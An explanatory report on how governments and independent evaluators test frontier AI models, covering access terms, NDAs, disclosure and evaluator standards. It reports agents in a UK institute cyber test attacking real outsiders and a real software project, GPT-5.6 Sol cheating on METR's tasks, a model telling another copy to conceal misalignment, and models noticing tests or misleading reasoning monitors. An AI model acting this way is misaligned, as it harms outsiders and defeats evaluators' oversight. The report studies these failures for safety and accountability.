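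The second exercise examined whether models refuse harmful requests in languages other than English. Participants tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, and human reviewers sometimes disagreed with the language models the institutes used to grade the answers. The third exercise, which UK AISI reported in July 2025, examined AI agents, covering fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information.

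The models in the first two exercises had downloadable weights, so each institute could run the same model without the developer's consent. The exercises help show how closely government evaluators agree on a measurement, but they set no precedent for sharing access to a closed model among ten governments, which would be much harder to negotiate.

The network met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed its first best practice document. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document should make evaluations by different groups easier to compare. To address a problem from the joint exercises, it separates how evaluators obtain a model's answers from how they score them. Scoring should always follow the same criteria, but prompts and settings may vary, since a prompt that suits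 one model can hide what another can do. Evaluators who adjust their prompts should record each change, why they made it and how it affected the results. When software grades the answers, evaluators should compare a representative sample of its grades with human judgements.

The document covers only existing automated tests, mostly of capabilities, which are a small part of what government institutes do. It excludes tests of safeguards, agents and harmful tendencies, as well as human uplift studies and the interpretation of results. It therefore leaves out most of the tests that need special cooperation from a developer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says it chose this scope because new evaluators will probably start with automated tests. Its members plan guidance on agents next.

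### What members share and what they keep

The Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote the AAIMES Network's fullest public guidance on disclosure, *What information should AI evaluators share?* It recommends that evaluators be open by default and publish the purpose and method of a test, the exact version and settings of the model, the limitations of the results, any conflict of interest and the statistical uncertainty. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for instance, its score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 89 per cent, so another model that scores 87 may be no better.

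The guidance distinguishes three audiences for the rest:

- The public gets enough to understand a result, such as a general description of a hazardous dataset and how the evaluators built it.
- Trusted bodies, including the network's members, may receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. An account of a successful jailbreak, for example, could go to other government institutes.
- Developers may need the detailed findings, including specific weaknesses, so that they can fix them.

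Evaluators should also keep a large share of their test questions private, as SecureBio does with some of its own.

Members do not have to follow this advice. The Canadian institute justifies secrecy by citing the risks of misuse, weakened safety and spoiled tests. It does not discuss developers' commercial secrets, a common reason for removing material from evaluators' reports. It also does not say whether an institute may share what it learned from a model that a developer let only that institute test. That presumably depends on each institute's agreement with the developer, so a British finding about an unreleased American model might never reach Canada or Kenya.

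### The Mythos 5 incident of July 2026

Two days after UK AISI announced the best practice document, an AI agent in one of the institute's tests began acting against people unconnected to the test. The institute's security staff noticed three days later, on 28 July, when monitoring showed unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

The institute had been comparing seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. It found 19 unsanctioned actions, spread across ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to compromise a real open-source software project, but the human maintainer refused its contribution. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

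In negotiations, the usual concern about evaluators' security is that they might leak a model. The RUSI researchers' seven categories of risk, for example, cover theft, exposure and misuse by people. In this incident, the model itself acted on outsiders, using the special access that the institute had obtained to test it properly. The institute had deliberately given it internet access and switched off its cyber filters.

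UK AISI therefore had to report on its own conduct as well as the model's. It worked with GitHub, which hosts the software project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. It also contacted other affected parties. On 4 August, a week after the alert, it published its account, admitting that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved and that nobody had built real-time monitoring for the test. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. The institute noted that the prompt did not fully explain the misbehaviour, because the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had the necessary instructions.

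The developers did not publicly contest this. Anthropic thanked the institute for its leadership, and OpenAI used its post to call for better standards for testing environments, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (August 2026). OpenAI also disclosed a separate incident in a test with the security company Irregular.

Outside experts were harsher about the monitoring. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thought the experiment was reasonable and the disclosure was right, but he also had reservations about the lack of purpose-built monitoring. The institute deserves credit for its prompt disclosure, but that does not excuse running highly capable hacking agents on the open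 internet for days with only general security checks.

### How the institute and Anthropic exchanged evidence

In an ordinary evaluation, the developer holds most of the evidence and the evaluator has to ask for it. In this case, the institute had the transcripts, and Anthropic needed them to learn what its model had done. Anthropic could offer its knowledge of how it had trained Mythos 5, which the institute lacked.

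According to Järviniemi and colleagues, a small number of researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive information removed. The two teams shared and discussed their findings as they worked. The institute based all the results in its report on the full transcripts, but replaced identifying details with placeholders in the excerpts it published.

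In August, UK AISI said it intended to ask METR for an independent review, and by October it was giving METR the transcripts and accompanying access. The review matters because the first two investigators both had a stake in the outcome, since Anthropic had made the model and UK AISI had designed the test. Anthropic had separately signed an agreement with METR about four earlier incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations.

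The institute and Anthropic each published an account on 23 October. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, calls the result a joint review, but UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) uses the same word for the institute's report. The two organisations wrote their accounts separately but did not work in isolation from each other.

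### Where the two accounts differ

Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagree more about what its behaviour implies for other models.

The institute's team restarted Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to submit malicious code to the project. Long tasks produce more text than a model can process at once, so the software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the target was a real person outside the test. They either let the model continue, with simulated responses in place of the real internet, or asked it directly about the target. After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when allowed to continue, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added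 an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues stress that the problem extends beyond Mythos 5. Six of the seven models they tested this way, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked even though they said when asked that doing so would hurt real people. Mythos 5 looks more exceptional in Anthropic's figures. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, against 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The results need not conflict, because the two teams measured different things. The institute's replays started when Mythos 5 was already about to submit the code, and a model may be more likely to continue a plan in its own notes than to start one.

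The two also disagree about why newer models behave better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic may have improved its training, or newer models may be better at noticing tests. The institute ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack in 60 per cent of samples, while the later Anthropic models did so in 1 per cent or fewer. But the later models suspected much more often that they were in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they respect the limits people set for them. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore decline to attribute the improvement to better alignment, since a model may behave well only because it suspects it is being tested.

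In September, while assessing its own earlier incidents, Anthropic had offered evidence for the first explanation. It found that its released models had generally become less prone to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that favour continuing its task. When it added more alignment exercises to training, the bias fell on a test it had kept separate. Anthropic presented this as a hypothesis, and was also cautious about its simulated tests. In one, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, against roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The institute's simulations gave rates of 1 per cent and 0.3 per cent for the two newer models. Both organisations found an improvement, but the rates depend so heavily on the test that neither set measures how often such behaviour would occur in real use.

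The explanations are compatible, and better training could account for part of the change. But only Anthropic can examine that training, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. The institute has no such interest, but it lacks the records of how Anthropic trained the later models, and a closer look at the transcripts would not supply them.

Anthropic and the institute also emphasise different things about monitoring. In October Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. Based on Anthropic's analysis of an earlier Mythos 5 incident, the institute warned that a model which convinces itself its targets are fake can mislead a monitor that reads its reasoning. These statements may refer to different tools. Anthropic had reported in September that its live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour, but that an offline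 monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the earlier incident.

### Changes to the terms of testing

UK AISI used to grant internet access routinely for cyber tests but now requires a specific justification for it. It is also introducing finer network controls and monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run. Anthropic has set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Developers that share such models now have a stronger reason to inspect an evaluator's security first, and evaluators with fewer resources than UK AISI may find the conditions hard to meet.

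## Pre-release tests under non-disclosure agreements

Government institutes can offer a developer classified knowledge and some political goodwill in return for early access to a model. Private evaluators such as METR and SecureBio have less to offer, and they usually test unreleased models under a contract that includes a non-disclosure agreement. Both tested new OpenAI models in the summer of 2026 and disclosed enough about the conditions to show how such contracts work.

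### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR received API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" (helpful-only) version, and could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up the model in Codex, its coding agent, and updated answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR project. METR did not report any access to the model's internals, so this was black-box access on Charnock and colleagues' scale, but it was much more than most outside evaluators got.

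METR usually expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that it estimates the model would complete half the time. It bases this on the model's successes and failures on a suite of software tasks, each with an estimate of how long it would take a person. A model with a two-hour time horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

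This measurement failed because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model's interim submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software, but noted that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect the rate.

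METR calculated the time horizon in three ways, and the results were far apart:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable |

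The same set of attempts can produce three different time horizons, depending on how METR treats cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, the model's success rate is 30 per cent, so its time horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent and the horizon is longer than 16 hours. If METR excludes the four cheating attempts, the rate is 50 per cent and the horizon is about 16 hours, but that estimate is based on only six tasks.

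Each method relies on a doubtful assumption. A model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model did not do. Leaving the attempt out treats the remaining tasks as a fair sample, although a model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. Here, leaving attempts out also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

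Cheating had distorted METR's results before, but by less. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, then lowered it to about 6 after human reviewers found that some successes came from cheating. The higher estimate was about twice the lower one for GPT-5.4, compared with more than 20 times for GPT-5.6 Sol.

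METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for rating dangerous capabilities. METR based these conclusions partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

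OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found this somewhat reassuring because the misbehaviour was fairly blatant and OpenAI had caught it. This suggested to METR that the company would also catch something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

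The weak point in this argument is that catching clumsy misconduct gives little evidence of how much subtle misconduct goes unnoticed. METR accepts that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot settle the question, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### OpenAI's right to approve the report

METR put a note on independence at the top of its post. It had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, the company's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post before publication.

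METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the reviewers would look for confidential information and would not judge its conclusions about risk. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight that the public can rely on. It still supported the arrangement as a way to try third-party evaluation without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

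OpenAI had published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators seven months earlier, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The excerpts are illustrative, and METR's contract may differ. The excerpted terms let evaluators use their work for non-commercial research and publication if they reveal no confidential information and get OpenAI's written approval first. Confidential information includes the outputs of non-public models, anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using them, and the terms of the contract.

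A model version is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public when the evaluator wants to publish. Once the model is released, its ordinary outputs are no longer confidential on that ground, and METR says it can freely publish the parts of its evaluation that depend only on public information. But developers rarely release a version without guardrails or the raw chain of thought, so the deeper an evaluator's access, the more of its findings need the developer's permission. A finding serious enough to stop a release could also stay confidential for longer than a minor one, because the model would remain non-public. One of the excerpts, however, ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets.

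OpenAI says its review checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Accuracy is a broader ground for review than the one in METR's informal understanding, and a developer that dislikes a finding will often believe it is inaccurate.

Some evidence suggests that evaluators can publish unwelcome results under these conditions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* disclosed that the model refused only 66 per cent of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90 per cent. SecureBio ran that part of its assessment after the limited release. Under its published policy, developers can identify confidential business information but not approve the conclusions, a narrower role than METR's agreement gave OpenAI.

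Outsiders could not easily detect an abuse of the approval right, because a blocked conclusion would be missing and the evaluator might be unable to explain why. METR's disclosure helps because readers now know that the right exists, but they have to take METR's word that OpenAI did not use it to change the findings.

### SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It planned to have government agencies and independent AI safety organisations evaluate those capabilities before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and rated it Critical for cybersecurity, the first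 of its models to reach that level.

SecureBio had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to assess Astra's biological abilities but received four, while AEF-1 says that at least 20 are often necessary. Only 18 business days fell between OpenAI's announcement and the release, so even an evaluator who started on the next working day would have had fewer than 20. OpenAI was also tightening its security during this period and had paused any work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements, which may have left less time for outside evaluators.

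SecureBio had fairly extensive access to GPT-6 Astra. It tested an early checkpoint, a version without biological safeguards and two versions with them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release. Astra scored 57.8 per cent on SecureBio's test of practical virology, the highest SecureBio had recorded. It scored 61.6 per cent on a test of very rare expert knowledge, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6 per cent.

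SecureBio also tested whether the version without safeguards could evade the checks that DNA-synthesis companies use to screen orders. One response was the first SecureBio had seen receive full marks on both grading criteria. Expert reviewers had concerns about its efficiency and reliability, so they could not say whether it would work in practice.

These results fit Charnock and colleagues' view that a short window is enough to run existing tests but not to design new ones. In four days, SecureBio produced a set of scores but did not settle the question of real-world use, which matters more for public safety. OpenAI's summary of the assessment in the system card omits how long the testing lasted. NPR reported that the public learned about the four days from SecureBio's disclosure. SecureBio publishes its own reports or statements alongside the developer's partly to keep people from taking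 its findings out of context.

SecureBio's other work for OpenAI helps separate the effects of time and depth of access. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio had two checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the content filters off. The model still refused many of the more complex tasks, which made those results hard to interpret. Three biologists spent a combined total of about 22 hours talking to the models, and SecureBio did not systematically test whether the safeguards would resist a jailbreak. With GPT-5.6 Sol two months later, SecureBio also had a railfree version, so refusals hid less of the model's ability. Although this gave SecureBio deeper access, its testing time had still not improved when it tested GPT-6 Astra.

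The next Astra model got a longer test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates:

- 26 October: SecureBio received access.
- 30 October: it delivered preliminary findings.
- 6 November: it received updated versions that were candidates for release.
- 13 November: it delivered its final report.
- 17 November: OpenAI released the model.

SecureBio's most important finding was that an early version, with the outer content filters off, rarely refused to help evade DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the update strengthened a second layer of defence rather than fixing a weakness that ordinary users could have exploited.

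This is the clearest case among these tests of an outside finding that changed a model before release. SecureBio had preliminary findings after only four days, so the extra days may not have been the main reason. The two weeks that followed helped because OpenAI could change the model and SecureBio could check the result, which would have been impossible with a four-day window ending at release.

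The number of days can also overstate how much testing evaluators do. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) described evaluators who shared a single connection to a model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators accept such conditions because the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require third-party evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

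### What OpenAI offers evaluators

OpenAI's November 2025 post describes three kinds of outside assessment. One is independent evaluation, in which an organisation such as METR applies its own methods to an early model. Another is expert probing, in which specialists try the model on problems from their own field. For example, biologists used scenarios they had written themselves to test how much a version that never refuses would help them, compared with how much it would help a novice.

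The third kind, a methodology review, is for tests that outsiders cannot realistically run. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open model, it wanted to know whether a malicious person could retrain the model to be dangerous in biology or hacking. Few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment for such an experiment, so OpenAI ran it and had outside assessors review its methods and results over several weeks. The company changed its final procedure in response, published which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it rejected the others. Reviewers can find mistakes in an experiment this way, but they depend on the developer to show them everything relevant.

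By default, evaluators get the models that OpenAI intends to release. OpenAI also provides versions with fewer safeguards, access to the chain of thought, or non-public information when it agrees that an evaluation needs them. It offers all evaluators payment or free use of its models, and some decline. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the result.

The playbook of May 2026 is more technical. Much of it covers the "harness", the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep track of its work and retry failed steps. A weak harness can hide what a model can do. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work while keeping the important parts. Scores also depend on how much computing the model may use. In a UK AISI test, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and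 performance was still rising at the upper limit. OpenAI argues that evaluators should describe such a score as a lower bound. The same applies to scores from short tests with tight usage limits.

OpenAI advises evaluators on how to get the strongest performance from its models. It asks those who measure capabilities to run at least one baseline in Codex, because users are likely to work with the model in a similar way. It also provides reasoning traces, records of a model's chain of thought, where evaluators need them to detect deception or deliberate underperformance. METR and Apollo Research have had this access since GPT-5.

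Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 shows that reasoning traces can reveal what a model's answers do not. Apollo told the model that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, which suggested that it was not underperforming on purpose. But in 52 per cent of these samples, its reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison samples.

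Advice from the developer could compromise an evaluator's independence if it steered the test towards a result that suits the developer. The risk seems small when the advice is about how to get the model's strongest performance, because a higher score for a dangerous ability is usually bad for the developer. SecureBio accepted such suggestions for GPT-5.6 Sol and kept control of its methods. Advice that lowers an estimate of risk deserves more scrutiny. For example, OpenAI warns that safeguard tests with too large a budget can exaggerate a problem. The warning can be correct, but the developer benefits if evaluators accept it too readily.

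Both documents are more favorable to evaluators on technical help than on the terms of the work. Neither commits OpenAI to a minimum testing period, and the 2025 post confirms the company's right to approve publications.

### How METR keeps developers' secrets

A developer takes a risk each time it shares an unreleased model, and an evaluator that leaked information would probably lose access to other developers' models too. According to METR, as of February 2026 it assigned information to one of six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed", and marked documents and chat channels with the level so that staff did not have to remember it.

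When a developer provides a non-public model, METR gives the model an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it means, and they refer to the developer as the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers on that evaluation can query the model and read its answers. They work in a copy of METR's analysis code that their colleagues cannot open.

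METR also trains its staff to avoid accidental disclosures, partly through mock questioning. Its list of easy mistakes includes revealing names in calendar entries that appear on meeting-room displays, and betting on public prediction markets about topics on which METR may have inside knowledge. Staff should not confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because outsiders could work out by elimination which models it does have access to. METR logs and reviews slips and near misses.

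These rules limit what other people can learn. Colleagues outside the project cannot check the raw results. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether METR never tested a model or tested it and cannot discuss it. Staff may comment on developers only on the basis of public information, even when they know more, and METR asks them to avoid sweeping remarks, such as saying that a particular company has nothing close to a certain capability.

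An older dispute concerned secrecy about funding. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with mostly unpublished answers. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch was contractually barred from saying so until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. OpenAI advertised a score of about 25 per cent for o3, compared with less than 2 per cent for earlier models. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. It then emerged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, with only a verbal agreement not to train on them.

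Epoch admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. This did not show that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems, and Epoch was holding some of them back to check the company's results. The late disclosure did the damage because readers had judged the benchmark and the score without knowing who had paid for the test. SecureBio now discloses in every public report whether it received funding, and it forbids developers to train on any of its evaluations.

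### OpenAI's response to incidents in outside tests

Confidentiality rules protect a model from people, but in the incidents of summer 2026, models reached outside the test. On 4 August, UK AISI published its account of the Mythos 5 incident, and OpenAI (2026) gave details of the separate incident at Irregular.

Irregular had told OpenAI's models to find hidden information in a simulated environment. The environment was supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real internet domain. A model attacked the real website, apparently through a basic security flaw, then found login credentials and used them. Irregular found no effect beyond that site's own data. It paused the evaluations and told OpenAI on 29 July. Irregular also reported related incidents with other developers' models in the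 same environment.

OpenAI set no new conditions for outside testers in this statement. It promised to review its approach in the following weeks, including how it:

- identifies higher-risk evaluations and agrees on their scope
- decides on requests for internet access or reduced safeguards
- sets expectations for isolation, the handling of credentials, monitoring and when to stop a test
- handles notifications about incidents and passes them to the right people

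It also planned to bring together national AI institutes, evaluators and other developers to discuss shared practices. Three days later, it announced its concerns about Astra and said it would give outside testing partners guidance and security measures for evaluating the model's more dangerous abilities.

Including notification on the list made sense because UK AISI did not tell OpenAI about its incident until 3 August, six days after detecting it. Irregular had not noticed that its environment was online. Stricter conditions would address both problems, but they would also give developers more say over how outsiders test. OpenAI acknowledged this tension and said it aimed to preserve rigorous independent evaluation while making the tests safer.

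### METR's pilot with four developers

A pre-release evaluation covers one model at one company. In early 2026, METR ran a broader pilot with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI that examined the risk of people losing control of advanced AI agents. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements, outlines the terms. METR got technical access to each company's models and reviewed non-public information about their capabilities, alignment and control measures.

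METR then wrote a private report for each company and a single public report of more than 300 pages covering all four. The private reports presumably let METR give each company criticism that it could not publish, and the joint report let the public learn something without exposing any one company alone. However, a reader may not be able to tell which company a general finding describes. The firm calls the public report the first independent assessment of these risks across the industry, though as METR's adviser it had a reason to present the project favourably.

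After the pilot ended, METR received OpenAI's updated answers to the pilot questionnaire as part of the material for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it did not have to start over with each new model.

### Researchers without a contract

Most people who study AI models have no agreement with the developer, so they avoid the approval clauses but get no early access. They risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats if a test, such as an attempted jailbreak, breaks the terms of service.

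In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers for two commitments in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect the same researchers from losing their accounts. This second commitment matters because a company can stop a project by suspending an account, without going to court. Several hundred people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

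Researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence repeated the call at a workshop in October 2024, according to Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton technology policy blog. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, compared AI research with his earlier work as a penetration tester, a field with rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when. For AI models, his process was little more than writing a paper and posting it online. He added that a flaw in a model's API can affect every company that builds on it, and that researchers don't know which of them to notify. Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face presented a possible system for reporting AI flaws, modelled on the one for software vulnerabilities, with an adjudication process.

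As of 2026, these researchers are only partly protected. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. The policy concerns security flaws, so it may not cover research on bias or deception, and it does not stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

The EU's Code of Practice gives the most specific protection. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models, and not to retaliate against them legally or technically for their tests or publications. The evaluators must meet conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service and following the developer's procedure for reporting flaws. The developer can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days. This limit gives outside researchers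 a stronger right to publish than evaluators have under contracts like the ones OpenAI excerpted, which set no deadline for the company's approval. But the Code binds only the developers that signed it, and these protections apply only after a model's release.

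## The associations of evaluators and developers

An evaluator that negotiates alone with a developer has little leverage. Some evaluators have formed the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common terms. The developers have an older association, the Frontier Model Forum, and the two groups differ on how much outsiders should see.

### The AI Evaluator Forum

Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce's *Governance* page describes the forum as a network of third-party evaluators who set standards for oversight together. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) counts twelve member organisations. They include METR, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington advocacy group, and Guidelight, which works on AI standards.

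The members can agree on standards, publish them and campaign for them, but they cannot make a developer share a model, extend a test or allow a report to be published. They could gain some power by jointly refusing to work on terms that fall short of the standards, but an evaluator that refuses gives up its own access, and the developer can hire someone else. SecureBio, an early adopter of the Forum's standard, went ahead with its test of GPT-6 Astra even though it got less time than OpenAI had agreed to.

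### AEF-1 and its checklist

The Forum published that standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025. Its full title is "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations", and it is about 19 pages long, including a checklist that the evaluator fills in.

On independence, the AEF-1 standard requires that the developer, which it calls the system provider, has not exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. The checklist also includes a question about whether anyone on the evaluation team simultaneously works for the developer or one of its direct competitors.

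In a hypothetical case, a small company is testing developer A's newest model. Developer B, a rival of A, owns 10 per cent of the company. One of the company's testers left A last month, and another has a job interview there next week. The company meets the control condition because A does not control it, but it must disclose B's stake. It can truthfully answer "no" to the employment question because neither tester currently works for A. The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts should still lead a careful evaluator to mention the interview, but a careless one could complete the checklist without thinking of it.

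In November 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic while one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that METR answered "no" to a checklist question about simultaneous employment. The answer was literally correct, and METR went further than the question required by disclosing the job talks to readers in a section about its process, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them.

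The condition on time is looser. AEF-1 says only that 20 business days are "often" necessary, so even a four-day test does not automatically breach the standard. If an evaluator publishes its dates, readers can at least compare the length of its test with that norm.

The Forum has cited three early adopters of AEF-1, all of them evaluators. Transluce used it for an evaluation of how models behave in conversations about mental health, METR used it for the public report from its pilot with four developers, and SecureBio used it in its published principles. This is a reasonable start for a standard less than a year old. But while an evaluator can adopt the disclosure conditions by itself, it needs the developer's agreement to get more time or deeper access.

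### The letter on embedded evaluators

In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms, the Forum published an open letter on the terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), dated 18 September, asks every frontier developer to bring in such evaluators and sets five conditions:

- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts. Frontier AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and do not make any payment depend on the findings.
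- **Several viewpoints.** Each developer takes in more than one organisation, covering different risks, and lets them explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access. They can also speak to the company's board promptly and without a filter.
- **Protection from retaliation.** Developers do not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, including through lawsuits, and evaluators can count on keeping their funding.
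- **Access.** Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to staff one-to-one. Developers may withhold sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

METR's contract for GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed the transparency condition, because OpenAI had to approve the report. The letter allows developers only a time-limited redaction process, solely to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. Those grounds are still broad enough that a developer could plausibly describe many embarrassing technical details as intellectual property, and the letter names nobody to settle disputes over redactions.

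The right to speak to the board is less prominent but may matter as much. An evaluator that finds something alarming in an unreleased model may be unable to publish the result for months, but under these terms it could at least tell the directors, who can overrule the executives responsible for the release.

The access condition goes beyond any access METR or SecureBio reported in their tests of OpenAI's models. In some ways it also exceeds AL3, the deepest of Charnock and colleagues' three levels, because it covers offices, internal tools and conversations with staff as well as the model. This breadth makes the condition hard to satisfy, because senior employees have contracts, years of vetting and a personal stake in keeping the company's secrets, and a developer would need comparable assurance from evaluators who may work with its competitors next.

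More than 100 people signed at first, and the number later passed 200. They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and staff from METR, SecureBio and Transluce. All signed in a personal capacity, so METR, for example, did not promise to turn down work on worse terms. Several signatories lead organisations that developers might hire as evaluators, but their interest in the terms is fairly mild because the terms would also restrict who could do evaluations and how they could be paid.

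The signatories want such conditions standardised, codified and enforced. They describe embedded evaluation as a complement to public transparency and wider access for independent researchers.

### Who pays the evaluators

California legislators raised the conflict-of-interest problem that autumn. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state assembly member, pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Bak-Coleman's criticism, published on 28 November, also applies to evaluators that take no money from developers.

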